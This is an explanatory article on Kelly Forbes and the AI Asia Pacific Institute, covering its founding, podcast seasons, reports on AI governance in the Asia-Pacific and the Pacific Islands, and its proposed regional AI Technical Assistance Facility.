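# Kelly Forbes and the AI Asia Pacific Institute: founding, mission and programs

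## How Kelly Forbes and the institute began, 2018 to 2020

The AI Asia Pacific Institute (AIAPI) is a small research and advocacy organization that studies how Asia-Pacific countries govern artificial intelligence and argues for closer cooperation among them. According to press reports, it is based in Singapore. Its head is the lawyer Kelly Forbes, listed as President and Executive Director in The AI Summit Singapore's *Kelly Forbes*, a speaker profile for a May 2026 conference. The board chair is Peter Brimble, a specialist in private-sector development who once led work for the Asian Development Bank in Cambodia and Myanmar, according to Development Asia's *Peter Brimble*, a profile on an event site. The institute publishes reports, records a podcast and holds webinars.

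AI governance means the laws, rules, standards and institutions that steer how people build and use AI. When the institute began, around 2018, investment in AI was growing faster than the rules for it. In May of that year, *Global AI Dialogue Series* (2018), an account by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center of a workshop on Asia-Pacific and US policy, described heavy investment in AI on both sides of the Pacific and the new governance problems that came with it, including privacy. Nobody was coordinating a response for the whole of Asia. According to *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026), Asia still has no continent-wide initiative comparable to the African Union's AI strategy.

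The lack of a framework does not prove that governments want one. The institute later made a more modest case for cooperation in its *Trustworthy AI Report* (2023). It argued that countries tend to promote AI before they regulate it comprehensively, so richer countries may well write rules before poorer ones, which would then benefit from seeing how the early rules worked. This is a reason to share experience across borders, but not yet a reason to adopt common rules.

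AIAPI was one of several groups trying to bring the region together, and it worked without a university's backing. In early 2020, the Centre for AI and Data Governance (CAIDG) at Singapore Management University hosted an Asian Dialogue on AI Governance, with Microsoft's support and more than eight academic partners (CAIDG, 2020). The organisers hoped the Dialogue would become a leading forum for settling questions of AI regulation in Asia.

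### Trustworthy AI, soft law and hard law

The AI Asia Pacific Institute took much of its early vocabulary from Europe. In 2019 the High-Level Expert Group on AI, a panel that advised the European Commission, published its Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI, which defined trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust. The institute adopted this definition, and its 2021 website, *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, defines "lawful" as complying with laws and regulations, "ethical" as adhering to ethical principles, and "robust" as safe, secure and reliable. *Assessing the State of AI Policy* (2024) also lists G20 principles for the "responsible stewardship of trustworthy AI". The G20 includes Australia, China, India, Indonesia, Japan and South Korea.

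What a system must do to meet the definition depends on a country's laws. Hard law means binding statutes and regulations that a court or regulator can enforce, while soft law means guidelines, principles and voluntary codes that carry no legal penalty. Where no statute deals specifically with AI, a system can be "lawful" simply by obeying general rules on privacy or product safety, and the ethical part of the definition then depends almost entirely on soft law.

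Australia applies both voluntary principles and binding law to AI. Its industry department released a voluntary AI Ethics Framework in 2019 with eight principles, including fairness, accountability, and privacy protection and security. The AI Asia Pacific Institute notes that the framework follows the European guidelines, among other international work. The Privacy Act 1988 is legally binding, and Australia's information commissioner used it to act against Clearview AI, a facial recognition company that had scraped people's photographs from social media without permission.

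Other early efforts in the region were similar. *Assessing the State of AI Policy* lists the Beijing AI Principles among Asia-Pacific developments, alongside China's Next Generation AI Development Plan, which is more an industrial strategy than a code of ethics. Singapore's central bank issued principles of fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency for financial firms that use AI. By 2023 most countries that the institute examined still leaned towards soft law, and few had shown much willingness to pass hard law.

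### Forbes's legal career

Forbes came to AI from law. The fullest account of her career is a year-by-year list from Champions Speakers, a British agency that books her talks. It includes a Bachelor of Laws from UNICURITIBA, a university in Brazil, study of equity law at the University of Auckland, a certificate of proficiency in law from the Queensland University of Technology, and a Graduate Diploma in Legal Practice from the Australian National University.

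The agency also describes her as a lawyer qualified in both common and civil law, as does Development Asia's event profile, *Kelly Forbes*. Past court decisions bind later courts in common-law countries, such as Australia and Singapore, while civil-law countries, such as Brazil and Japan, rely chiefly on written codes. Neither profile links a degree to either qualification, though her Brazilian degree and Australian diploma fit the description. Knowing both systems is of some use in comparing AI rules across the Asia-Pacific, because the region contains both and a rule written for one may not suit the other.

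Her first listed job, in 2012, was as a legal researcher at the State Revenue Office, a tax authority. In 2015 she was a legal assistant at the international law firm Norton Rose Fulbright. Neither entry mentions AI. In those years, before her name was linked with AIAPI, she also held more senior posts in the International Law Association, a body of lawyers and scholars who study and develop international law. Champions Speakers lists her as secretary and president of the association's Victorian chapter, part of its Australian branch, from 2013, and as a founding member of its Singapore branch in 2015.

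The next three entries date from 2020, when Forbes became executive director of the institute, a guest lecturer at Bond University in Queensland, and a founding member of the review board of *AI and Ethics*, a Springer Nature journal. A second agency, Motivational Speakers Agency, lists the same posts and degrees. This adds little confirmation, since both agencies market Forbes as a speaker and probably worked from the same material.

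### Who founded the institute, and when

Sources differ on Forbes's part in the founding. Notes to an episode of the podcast *Justice Matters*, apparently from 2023 and reproduced in Audible's *Kelly Forbes*, describe her as "CEO and founder" and the institute as a think tank and research organisation. Champions Speakers lists her as executive director from 2020, and Motivational Speakers Agency writes that she "was appointed" to the post that year. The speaker agencies do not call her CEO or founder.

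Both agencies use the word "founding" for the Singapore branch of the International Law Association and for the journal's review board, but not for the organisation she runs. This is odd, because having founded the organisation would be the better selling point. Development Asia also leaves the word out, and calls her President and Executive Director.

The two versions may well be compatible. Founders of small institutes often run them informally at first and take a title once there is a legal entity or a board to confer one. If AIAPI began around 2018, an appointment in 2020 would fit that pattern. It would also help explain why the Champions list has no entries between 2015 and 2020, when the work must have started. Alternatively, somebody else may have set up the institute and Forbes taken charge of it later. None of these biographies names such a person, or any co-founder, so the first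 reading is simpler. But it depends on a guest introduction in a podcast, and hosts usually take those from the guest.

COVID-19 first appears in the notes to episode 8 of the institute's podcast, as an event already under way. The earlier episodes probably came out before the pandemic took hold in the spring of 2020, so the institute was probably active in public by the first months of that year at the latest. This is consistent with a 2018 start but does not establish one.

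The AI Asia Pacific Institute's legal form and place of registration are equally uncertain, and the biographies give neither. A disclaimer in its 2023 report covers its "members and advisors", which would suit an association or a non-profit company but could just as well describe a looser group. The press locates the institute in Singapore, yet Forbes's listed employment and teaching before and during 2020 point at least as much to Australia. An entry in a company or charity register would settle the founding year, the legal form and the names of the first directors.

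The biographies also do not quote Forbes on why the institute was founded. The closest thing to an early statement of purpose is the podcast trailer, in which the AI Asia Pacific Institute (2023) said that the rise of AI "presents important legal and ethical challenges for society". It promised to bring in industry leaders and the makers of new AI to debate these challenges.

### The first season of the podcast

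The trailer came after episode 5. The episodes just before it had a different focus, and a listener might have taken the series for a business podcast. Episode 3 was about smart cities and how technology could help cities with strained infrastructure house 6.5 billion people by 2050, and it included some discussion of ethics. In episode 4, Fabiana Barros, who had just completed a doctorate at the University of Melbourne, discussed how Australia's Centres of Research Excellence organise their work. In episode 5, Evan Shellshear, head of analytics at the consulting company Biarri, talked about cheap and low-risk ways to innovate.

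From episode 6, the programme came closer to what the trailer had promised. Michelle Hancic of Pymetrics, a New York start-up, discussed bias in hiring. Pymetrics replaces résumé screening with games that draw on neuroscience. Its software compares applicants by their traits instead of their schools and former employers, and the company intends the games to be free of discrimination. According to the notes, this is difficult because algorithms tend to reproduce the biases of the society that supplies their data. Hancic's company sells the games, however, and the notes include no independent test of whether the games treat applicants more fairly.

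In Episode 12, Antonio Feraco of TÜV SÜD, a German company that tests and certifies industrial products, described the company's attempt to develop a quality framework for AI. The AI Asia Pacific Institute presented this as a step towards a future scheme for certifying or accrediting AI systems. Such a scheme would fall between soft and hard law, because the law need not require a certificate, but buyers could insist on one, and an outside inspector would check the product against a standard.

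A more theoretical problem came up in episode 18, on Neuralink, which develops implants that connect brains to computers. Allan McCay, who teaches criminal law at the University of Sydney, asked what the "criminal act" would be if somebody committed a crime through a brain-computer interface. Criminal law generally requires an act as well as a guilty state of mind, and the act is usually a bodily movement. A person who sends a command by neural activity alone may not move. A court would have to treat either the mental effort or what the device did as the act, and both choices would extend existing doctrine.

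As the season went on, guests returned to the question of what ethical principles achieve in practice. In episode 9 Nathan Kinch, chief executive of Greater Than X, discussed whether ethical frameworks have any effect and whether regulation might follow. In episode 17 James Brusseau proposed scoring companies that depend on AI on nine indicators of how well their technology serves people, and using the total to guide investors. "The field of AI ethics is calling for implementation," said Merve Hickok, an independent consultant, in episode 25. The last episode, number 28, was titled "Beyond Ethical Principles in AI". The interviews raised doubts about principles without resolving them. These doubts applied directly to the region's soft law, because most governments there had at most published principles at the time.

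The season's coverage of the region was also uneven. Many guests worked in Australia, New Zealand or Singapore, and others came from Europe and North America. From episode 4 to episode 28, no guest worked mainly at an institution in Japan, South Korea, India or Indonesia. Kate MacDonald, New Zealand's fellow at the World Economic Forum, was one of the few guests who spoke for a government, and she made the season's plainest appeal for countries to work together on AI. This was a narrow range of guests for an institute with "Asia Pacific" in its name, though perhaps a natural one for a new organisation that had to rely on its own contacts.

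### The COVID-19 webinars and the first sponsor

During 2020 the institute also ran a series of online dialogues on COVID-19, and it released the second as episode 10 of the podcast, titled "The Next Wave of Innovation". The panelists were Hancic, who had appeared in episode 6, and Vincent Vuillard, co-founder of the consulting company FutureWork Studio. They discussed when and where people would work once the office was no longer the default, and whether the new habits would last. They also considered whether staff still "belonged" to one employer when companies had begun to collaborate closely, and why women and minority groups were losing jobs faster than men.

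None of these points is specifically about AI or its governance. Two ordinary episodes from the same months linked the pandemic to the institute's mission more clearly. In episode 8, Lizzie O'Shea, a lawyer and a founder of the Australian group Digital Rights Watch, discussed the technologies authorities were using to manage the virus. In the next episode, Kinch discussed how to use AI against COVID-19 while respecting privacy and other digital rights.

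The institute's only visible source of income from this period is sponsorship of its podcast. The notes to episode 7 invited sponsors to get in touch, and seven of the last nine episodes of the first season carried a message from Audible, the audiobook company, offering listeners two free audiobooks with a 30-day trial membership. The offer included a sign-up link, which suggests the common arrangement in which a podcast earns a fee for each new customer, but the AI Asia Pacific Institute disclosed neither the terms nor the amount. This income is unlikely to have paid for much research. Season 2 began in January 2021 without the Audible message, and the invitation to sponsors stopped after episode 32.

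## Surveys, country reports and the response to ChatGPT, 2021 to 2023

In 2021 the institute began doing research as well as interviews. On its website that year, it described its task as connecting the Asia Pacific region "in order to facilitate dialogue on AI". It called this collaboration key to trustworthy AI, which it defined, following Europe, as AI that is lawful, ethical and robust. It also quoted the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who imagined AI helping people work more productively, live longer and have cleaner energy. On the same page, the institute invited visitors to take a survey for a study of the state of trustworthy AI in the region.

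It is unclear what became of the survey. The website, the podcast notes and the institute's 2023 report give no sample size or results. If the institute relied on the website to recruit people, most respondents were probably already interested in AI ethics. Their answers would have shown what such people thought of the region's AI, not how trustworthy it was.

Any results are most likely to be in *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Asia-Pacific Region*, which the AI Asia Pacific Institute published in 2021 as the first of an annual series. The institute presented the 2022 edition as a continuation of that report, and in 2023 still referred readers to it for its definition of trustworthy AI.

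### Podcast seasons 2 and 3

Forbes hosted the second season of the podcast, which began in January 2021 and had better-known guests than the first. One was Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician whose book *Weapons of Math Destruction* the podcast had recommended in its Audible messages. Amba Kak and Shazeda Ahmed of the AI Now Institute, a research centre in New York, discussed the regulation of biometrics and China's market for software said to recognise emotions. Irakli Beridze, who led the AI centre at a United Nations crime research institute, thought the growing digital divide could be as dangerous as the climate crisis.

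The most relevant interview for the later reports was with Hilary Sutcliffe, who runs SocietyInside, a London non-profit. She argued that public trust will not follow unless people see soft law "actually working". This test is demanding because somebody has to check whether companies behave differently after a government publishes its principles.

The third season, which began that October, looked at how algorithms make decisions in particular industries. The AI Asia Pacific Institute's guests for the finance episode were David Hardoon and Hardeep Arora. Hardoon had been the first chief data officer of Singapore's central bank, where he worked on FEAT, the bank's principles for AI in finance. He had also helped set up Veritas, a consortium the bank backed, and Arora had worked on its first phase. In 2022 the bank published five white papers on how to evaluate AI against the FEAT principles,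 and the institute covered them in its 2023 report.

David Berend, who was leading work on a Singaporean standard for AI security, expected his team to publish it within two months. "Regulation is coming," he said. Priya Donti of Carnegie Mellon University discussed machine learning for power grids, where an algorithm has to work within the physics of the network as well as its regulations. The institute had also promised to cover social media, but the season ended after these three episodes without doing so.

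### Five countries in 2022

The institute's second report covered Singapore, Japan, South Korea, Australia and India. The institute assessed each country's best practices, opportunities, challenges and prospects for collaboration. It aimed to understand how each country approached trustworthy AI and then find common ground on which the five could cooperate.

The choice of countries limited what the comparison could show. Singapore, South Korea and Australia all ranked in the top ten of the 2022 Government AI Readiness Index, in which the British consultancy Oxford Insights rates how ready governments are to use AI in public services. What these countries have in common may not apply to Cambodia, which ranked 132nd of 181. The report also left out China, the region's largest developer of AI.

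The fourth season of the podcast was about this report. The trailer, the AI Asia Pacific Institute's *Season 4* (2022), came out on 29 June and described AI as "transnational and borderless". One episode covered the findings on Singapore, South Korea and Japan. Another, the AI Asia Pacific Institute's *The AI Landscape & Governance in Australia and India* (2022), followed on 1 August. The season therefore publicised the research more than it contributed to it, although some local experts could add to it in the interviews that followed.

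Arunima Sarkar spoke about India and Wan Sie Lee about Singapore. The notes to Lee's episode link to Veritas and to AI Singapore, a national research programme. Seongwook Heo, an associate professor of law at Seoul National University and a former judge of the Seoul Central District Court, described recent developments in South Korea. The interviews on India and South Korea partly filled the gap in the first season's coverage of the region. Japan and Australia had no dedicated guest interview.

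### Thirteen countries in 2023

By the time the third report appeared in the second half of 2023, the institute had begun to say that it "addresses the social, legal and ethical risks of artificial intelligence through international cooperation". In 2021, it had described cooperation as its purpose rather than as a means of dealing with risk. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 probably contributed to the change, since the report opens with generative AI and the harms it might cause.

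The new report covered 13 countries, up from five the year before, but in less depth, with about a page of text on each. The countries were Australia, Brunei, Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Japan, Malaysia, New Zealand, the Philippines, Singapore, South Korea, Thailand and Vietnam. The institute said it wanted to include more of Southeast Asia and to be more concise, but did not explain why it had dropped India, which the previous report had covered.

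Its main finding was that the region preferred soft law, with few countries willing to pass hard law. The AI Asia Pacific Institute attributed each country's choice to its regulatory philosophy, its stage of AI development and the concerns of its public. Among the thirteen, only China had binding national rules made specifically for AI, though South Korea and the Philippines had bills before their legislatures and Thailand had published a draft decree that would ban the riskiest systems.

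China built its rules one technology at a time. Since March 2022, companies that use algorithms to recommend content have had to avoid leading users into addiction or excessive spending, keep fake news from spreading and protect older people from fraud. Rules that followed in January 2023 prohibit the use of "deep synthesis", or highly realistic artificial media, for disinformation. Interim measures on generative AI, added in August 2023, require providers to choose training data in a way that respects intellectual property and reduces bias, and to ensure that their systems reflect the country's "core values". These measures apply only to services open to the public in China, so a laboratory can develop a model for research, or for use abroad, without following them.

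In 2021 Japan's economy ministry judged binding rules for AI in general "unnecessary at the moment", partly because it feared they would hold back innovation without controlling the risks. Some sectors did have binding rules. For example, firms that use algorithms for high-speed trading must have systems to manage the risk. Elsewhere, Japan relied on its Social Principles of Human-Centric AI, published in 2019, and left much of the design and monitoring of rules to private companies.

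Japan's copyright law is also unusually favourable to AI developers. It allows anyone to use a work without permission, to the extent necessary, if the purpose is not to enjoy the ideas or feelings the work expresses. Training a model usually qualifies, because the developer wants the statistical patterns in the text. Permission may still be needed if the use would unreasonably harm the copyright holder. The institute summarised the government's position as being that existing law does not protect copyrighted material in AI datasets, which is too strong given this limit.

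Cambodia had a digital economy framework for 2021 to 2035 but no rules specific to AI yet, and its first official report on the AI industry came out only in May 2023. In that report, the science ministry called for agreement on guiding principles and listed privacy, accountability and human values as concerns for any future law. In the near term, the government planned university courses, open-source communities and better infrastructure.

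These cases show a weakness in the main finding. A scale from soft to hard law puts Japan and Cambodia close together because neither had a general AI law, but Japan had considered one and rejected it, while Cambodia had hardly any AI industry to regulate. They would need quite different help from a regional body. Japan might want its partners to accept its standards, and Cambodia would need people who could write standards.

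*New Report Examines Generative AI Governance Frameworks Across the Asia-Pacific Region* (Future of Privacy Forum, 2024) later supported the institute's account of China. The Forum, a data protection think tank, compared generative AI governance in Australia, China, Japan, Singapore and South Korea, and described China's binding rules as unique.

South Korea's National Assembly passed a framework act on AI in December 2024, Japan's parliament passed an AI promotion act without fines in May 2025, and Vietnam's National Assembly passed an AI law in December 2025. Vietnam legislated before Australia, New Zealand or Singapore had any comparable act, contrary to the institute's expectation that richer countries might regulate first.

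### What the institute advised governments

The report ended with four recommendations for governments in general. The institute urged governments to involve universities, industry and civil society in writing rules, either by funding research on AI ethics and governance or by setting up forums where these groups can meet. It cited Singapore's AI Verify, a set of tools that organisations use to test their AI systems against recognised principles, as a model because Singapore draws on outside programmers to improve the tools.

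The AI Asia Pacific Institute also advised governments to maintain public trust. It said they should consult the public on proposed rules, as Australia was doing with a discussion paper on safe and responsible AI, and be clear about what they want the rules to achieve. It added that they need a system for monitoring compliance and holding someone responsible when things go wrong. This is the firmest advice in the report, and voluntary principles alone probably could not satisfy it.

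Although the institute's mission was international cooperation, it recommended surprisingly little on the subject. It suggested taking part in international forums such as the Global Partnership on AI, a group of governments that share research and experience, and watching how other countries regulate. It called harmonisation necessary but did not identify a rule or standard for the region to harmonise.

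Lastly, it asked governments to keep revising their regulations. They could use regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out new products under a regulator's supervision, or rules based on broad principles, and they could encourage self-regulation. Self-regulation conflicts somewhat with the call for accountability, since a company that regulates itself also decides when it has failed. A government could combine the two by letting companies choose their methods and checking the results, but the institute did not work out how.

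### Limits of the method

The institute credited two research interns, Joseph Negrine and Ruby Liptak, with researching and preparing the 2023 report. Wendy Bonython, an associate professor of law at Bond University, helped edit it, and the advisory board contributed its views. Forbes was a guest lecturer at Bond, which may explain the connection. The acknowledgements do not describe the university as a sponsor or formal partner.

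The report is a short desk review that usefully collects in one place what governments have published. Its sources, cited in more than a hundred endnotes, include statutes, ministry papers and translations of Chinese regulations. The report is less good at showing whether a policy works, because a strategy document records what a government intends. Learning what happened next usually requires interviewing officials, companies or critics.

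*Responsible AI in Southeast Asia* (Gonzalez, Kaul, Lee and colleagues, 2024), a larger study of the same period, combined desk research with interviews over an 18-month project that involved the US development agency USAID and the secretariat of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). The interviewees included an official from Cambodia's telecommunications ministry. The study found that many initiatives in the region falter because agencies duplicate or contradict each other's work, or are unsure of their mandates. It also found that governments tend to give responsible AI a lower priority than projects that attract venture capital.

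The two studies also disagree on dates. The institute placed Vietnam's national AI strategy in 2019 and the consultation on its draft AI standard in 2022. Gonzalez and colleagues dated the strategy to 2021, citing a Vietnamese government page, and the consultation to April 2023. The institute's date for the strategy is probably wrong. Some of its endnotes also refer readers to the wrong earlier note. For instance, one on Australia's discussion paper leads to a page about the country's ethics framework. These errors do not overturn the finding on soft law, but they are a reason to check dates before relying on them.

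Dependence on official sources is a more serious problem. In the chapter on Vietnam, the AI Asia Pacific Institute reported the information ministry's figures for posts that platforms had removed at the government's request in the first half of 2023, which were 2,549 on Facebook and 415 on TikTok. It presented the removals as governance of risks such as offensive material and disinformation, but did not discuss what the posts contained or whether any of them were political criticism. The chapter on South Korea has a similar fault. It treated an AI bill as though it were certain to become law, when a parliamentary committee had approved it in February 2023 but the full Assembly had yet to vote.

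### The ChatGPT project

A few months before the 2023 report, the institute began a separate project on ChatGPT. It interviewed four academics for a series in the fifth season of the podcast, *Examining Regulation for ChatGPT* (2023), and said it hoped to arrive at "tangible recommendations for regulators and policymakers". Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales (UNSW) and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, appeared together in a 75-minute episode on 16 May. Pedro Domingos, an emeritus professor at the University of Washington, came next. The series ended on 31 May with a 54-minute conversation with Luciano Floridi, a philosopher at Oxford and Bologna.

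The notes to these episodes describe the guests' careers but not their arguments. Their statements elsewhere around that time show where they differed. Russell had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in the development of more powerful AI systems. He said in the World Economic Forum's *What The Letter Demanding To 'Pause AI Experiments' Is Really About* that the technology was moving fast and governments slowly, and that a pause would let regulation catch up. Walsh held a similar view on the need for restraint. Griffith University called him a strong advocate for limits that keep AI improving people's lives in a biography for a public event. Both men had also campaigned against autonomous weapons.

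Domingos took the opposite view. "I don't think we're going fast enough," he told the Rotman School of Management, a business school in Toronto, later in 2023. He argued that if AI is going to cure cancer, for example, slowing it down also does harm. He later gave an interview to the technology podcast Machine Learning Street Talk, titled *AI should NOT be regulated at all!* Floridi wanted more regulation, and in *AI regulation in the UK* (2023), he and Roberts argued for stronger legal protections for British citizens.

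Russell and Domingos disagreed partly about which mistake would be harder to undo. Russell worried about releasing powerful systems before anyone had rules for them, while Domingos worried more that the benefits would arrive late or never. Neither position depends much on the Asia-Pacific, and Walsh was the only one of the four guests who worked there. The institute had interviewed regional experts for its 2022 report, but to discuss ChatGPT it mostly invited well-known figures from the United States and Europe.

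The AI Asia Pacific Institute's briefing note, *ChatGPT and Other Generative AI Systems*, probably came out in the second half of May, because the episode notes for Domingos and Floridi mention it and those for the first episode do not. In those episode notes, the institute described it as an outline of critical risks and potential concerns. The 2023 report cites the briefing note on the risks of disinformation, loss of privacy, intellectual property infringement and bias.

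The podcast notes contain none of the promised recommendations. The closest is the 2023 report's advice to keep regulation open to revision, which the institute justified by how quickly generative AI had changed. This advice falls somewhere between the guests' positions. Sandboxes and self-regulation would partly address Domingos's worry about slowing AI down, while Russell and Floridi could at least agree that governments should regulate. The institute did not endorse the pause that Russell wanted or name a specific duty that a regulator should impose on the makers of ChatGPT.

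By the end of 2023 the institute was taking this work to ASEAN, whose science and technology committee was preparing a discussion paper on generative AI. In December the institute shared draft reading material for a workshop on the subject, and Gonzalez and colleagues cited this draft as their source for the committee's plans. ASEAN lists the institute on the expert panel of a generative AI workshop, probably the same one, alongside USAID and UNSW's AI institute. More than 70 people attended, from ASEAN's member states and countries as far away as Jamaica.

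## The Pacific Islands, development work and partnerships, 2024 to 2026

In 2024 the institute turned to countries that its earlier reports had left out. *The State of Artificial Intelligence in the Pacific Islands* was the fourth report in its annual series, and Forbes wrote it with Peter Brimble, Simran Singh and Ian Yihwan Cho. It covers the 16 countries and territories that, along with Australia and New Zealand, make up the Pacific Islands Forum, the region's main political body. Their populations range from about ten million in Papua New Guinea to fewer than two thousand in Niue. According to the Pacific Islands News Association (PINA), the report also includes some analysis of Australia and New Zealand because both play a large part in the islands' economies and security.

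The podcast's sixth season accompanied the report. In the trailer, *Season 6* (2024), released on 16 August, the AI Asia Pacific Institute promised to hear from experts in the region on how AI could help with isolation, climate change and economic fragmentation.

### What the 2024 report found

Singh (2025), one of the report's authors, later summarised it for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute in *The State of Artificial Intelligence in the Pacific Islands*. According to this summary, none of the 16 had an active AI strategy. Their governments recognised that AI might matter and had started digital projects, from payment systems to medical records software. But they had no systematic rules or ethical frameworks for AI, and few had much data protection law.

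The report has three case studies. In Fiji, the UN Capital Development Fund worked with Tractable, a British AI company, on a smartphone app for reporting property damage after a disaster. The Australian government ran a six-month trial of generative AI in its public services with Microsoft. The International Monetary Fund developed a method of tracking the islands' trade from satellite data, to help governments respond to economic changes. Only the Fiji project gave islanders an AI tool to use, and the Australian trial did not take place in the islands. Outside organisations led all three, which tends to support the report's finding that local capacity was weak.

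The authors made five recommendations:

- Governments should develop guidelines and national AI strategies suited to the islands, with help from a new Pacific Islands AI Technical Assistance Facility.
- They should work together on regulatory standards so that AI systems can cross borders easily.
- They should make AI education available to everyone, especially in remote areas.
- They should cooperate more with regional and international bodies, including through a memorandum that ASEAN and the Pacific Islands Forum signed in 2023.
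- Pacific Islanders should take an active part in developing AI, which the authors call "AI agency".

### Fiji's place on the readiness index

Fiji ranked 96th of 193 countries on the Government AI Readiness Index, according to the report quoted in The Fiji Times' *Fiji ranked 96 in AI Readiness Index*. Nauru was the highest-ranked island country, scoring 13.44 points less than New Zealand. The other island countries on the index ranked outside the top 100.

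Nauru's lead is surprising, since it has only about 12,000 people. The index rates governments on three pillars: government, the technology sector, and data and infrastructure. A country can therefore do fairly well without an AI strategy, and its rank may reveal little about how much its ministries use AI. According to the report, the index also left out seven islands for lack of data. If all seven are among the report's 16, the index scored only nine of them.

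In their chapter on East Asia in the *Government AI Readiness Index 2023* (2024), Grau and Hankins reported an average score of 51.41 for East Asia and about 10 points less for the Pacific, compared with a world average of 44.94. Australia and New Zealand raise the Pacific average, so the average for the islands alone must be lower.

### How the Technical Assistance Facility would work

The Facility is the report's most concrete proposal. In Devpolicy Blog's *Bridging the divide* (2025), Brimble and David Hua, a technology policy researcher, gave it four tasks. It would help governments write and carry out national and regional AI strategies, and modernise and harmonise their regulations. It would also bring countries together on AI projects that benefit them all, and train specialists and the public.

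The main argument for sharing specialists is cost. A ministry in Tuvalu might need a lawyer who understands automated decisions for a few weeks while it drafts a bill, or an engineer to assess a system before it signs a contract, but it could hardly justify employing either full-time. Sixteen governments could keep a small team busy, and the team would learn from each assignment.

Neither Singh's summary nor the Devpolicy article specifies a budget, a host, a staff size or who would decide which requests come first. The last question matters because Papua New Guinea could easily take up most of a small team's time. There is also some risk that a donor-funded body would advise what donors prefer, although the authors want islanders to have more say over AI.

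Brimble had already led this kind of organisation, the DaNa Facility in Myanmar, a £25 million programme funded by the British government that promoted responsible business and financial inclusion, according to Development Asia. In September 2024 he extended the idea beyond the Pacific, calling for multiple "AI Technical Assistance Facilities" in his slides for the Asian Development Bank (ADB), *Building Responsible AI Ecosystems in the Asia Pacific Region* (Brimble, 2024).

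### Can the islands borrow their rules?

The authors believe the islands have a "late-mover advantage". The United States, China and the European Union have already published rules or guidelines, so an island government can adopt what works and skip the rest. It can also use Australia's and New Zealand's guidelines as models. This extends the institute's 2023 argument that poorer countries would benefit from seeing how earlier rules turned out.

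Yet the same report found that the islands are too scattered and too different for a single solution. The two claims are compatible if each government picks its own rules, and the Facility's promise of "country-focused" strategies suggests that this was the intention. The second recommendation, for consistent standards across the region, is harder to reconcile with the finding. Hua and Brimble acknowledged this difficulty in 2025 and wanted common technical standards and policy frameworks that were flexible enough for each country's circumstances.

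A definition of high-risk AI, or a method for testing a system, should work about as well in Samoa as in Singapore, but enforcement is much harder to copy. The EU can make foreign companies follow its AI Act because few want to lose access to its market. A country of 100,000 people has no such leverage, and a company might withdraw its product instead of complying. Islands that adopted the same rule together would have somewhat more bargaining power, which is probably the best argument for harmonising their rules despite their differences.

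To choose well, a government also needs experts who can tell which parts of a foreign law depend on courts, regulators or technical laboratories it does not have. The islands lack these experts, so the late-mover argument depends a good deal on the Facility or something like it.

*Australia and the EU should work with the South Pacific on AI* (2025), a commentary in The Strategist, which is published by an Australian security think tank, quoted the late-mover argument but placed it in a "battle of AI norms" between the United States, China and the EU. On this view, a government that borrows a rule may also appear to choose a side. The models it borrows from can also change, and the commentary noted that Washington had turned to deregulation by mid-2025. New Caledonia and French Polynesia, two of the report's 16, are French territories, so the EU's AI Act could eventually reach them through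 French law whatever their neighbours decide.

### Who took up the proposal

Some policy researchers supported the idea of a technical assistance facility. East Asia Forum's *Pacific island nations must reboot regional AI leadership*, which the Lowy Institute in Sydney also published, cites the 2024 report and says such a facility could supply expertise and strengthen partnerships. The commentary repeats much of the report's reasoning, including its point about one-size-fits-all solutions. It adds detail on Fiji, where the accounting firm KPMG had promised 40 jobs at an AI hub in Suva and the Chinese city of Guangzhou had donated an AI laboratory to a secondary school.

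The Devpolicy article, published on 11 July 2025, carries less weight as an endorsement because Brimble chairs the institute's board. It reached Pacific readers through fijivillage's *Bridging the divide* and the Pacific Island Times, which both republished it. Auckland University of Technology's *Moanaroa Pacific Research Guidelines* cite the report on what AI might do in the region, covering employment, health care, climate change and cultural heritage.

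Amanda Watson, a reader of the Devpolicy article, questioned whether Pacific countries needed separate AI strategies, suggesting they could perhaps cover AI in the digital strategies they already had or were writing. The institute agreed in principle that this was possible, but replied that AI was changing fast and a separate strategy would be easier to update. It cited ASEAN, which had added to its AI guide in January 2025 to deal with generative AI.

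The example is only a partial answer to Watson, because ASEAN's guide is voluntary advice, which is easier to revise than a national strategy that a cabinet has to approve. A small ministry also has to find people to write a second strategy and keep it current. Fiji has so far stayed closer to Watson's suggestion, with its cabinet approving a National Digital Strategy for 2025 to 2030 that includes AI. However, Hua and Brimble reported that Fiji and Papua New Guinea were also making progress on AI strategies.

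No government or donor appears to have set up or funded the Facility. In July 2025 Hua and Brimble wrote that no regional body dealt specifically with AI, and that neither the Pacific Islands Forum nor the region's meeting of technology ministers had announced a joint AI strategy. They pointed to interest from the Australian government and the ADB, both of which were supporting responsible AI work in the region.

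Donors have instead paid for separate projects that overlap with the Facility's tasks. In February 2025, the University of Technology Sydney announced that Australia's foreign ministry had taken on the university's Human Technology Institute as a partner (*HTI to work with Asia-Pacific leaders to promote safe and effective AI*, 2025). In May, the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP, 2025) signed an agreement with AI Singapore to expand AI learning in six pilot countries across Southeast Asia, the Pacific and the Caribbean. Some governments have also started their own projects. Tonga is rebuilding its public services around digital technology, including AI tools for citizens, according to UNDP's *The Pacific's Stake in Shaping AI's Future*. As more of this work goes ahead separately, it may become harder to persuade a donor that the region needs a new body.

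### Fiji in 2026

The institute wrote about Fiji again in a chapter for the International Science Council, which represents science academies and associations. In *Leading the Pacific Islands*, Forbes, Brimble and Bin Zaid (2026) argued that Fiji was moving from donor-led projects to its own digital policy. They described the digital strategy and the 2024 launch of a national AI Hub as turning points.

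The chapter's main example is again Tractable's app. After a cyclone or flood, a resident uploads photographs of the damage. The software then estimates the type and extent of the damage and verifies the claim, so that the insurer can pay within days instead of months. That payment time comes from Tractable's own 2022 announcement, and the chapter gives no count of claims settled or comparison with human assessors. Residents also need insurance and a working internet connection to use the app, and the chapter lists unreliable broadband on the outer islands among Fiji's problems.

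Academics and civil society groups in Fiji have warned that nobody there can audit imported AI, which leaves the country dependent on the vendors. If the software regularly undervalued a common type of house, the insurer and the families might not notice for a long time.

Fiji also faces more basic obstacles. About 85 percent of the country is online, but it has no high-performance computing facilities, so researchers who want to train large models have to do it elsewhere. The University of the South Pacific teaches some machine learning but has few places for postgraduates. Australia and New Zealand offer scholarships, but many graduates then work abroad. Scholarships can therefore make the shortage worse unless there are jobs for graduates to come back to.

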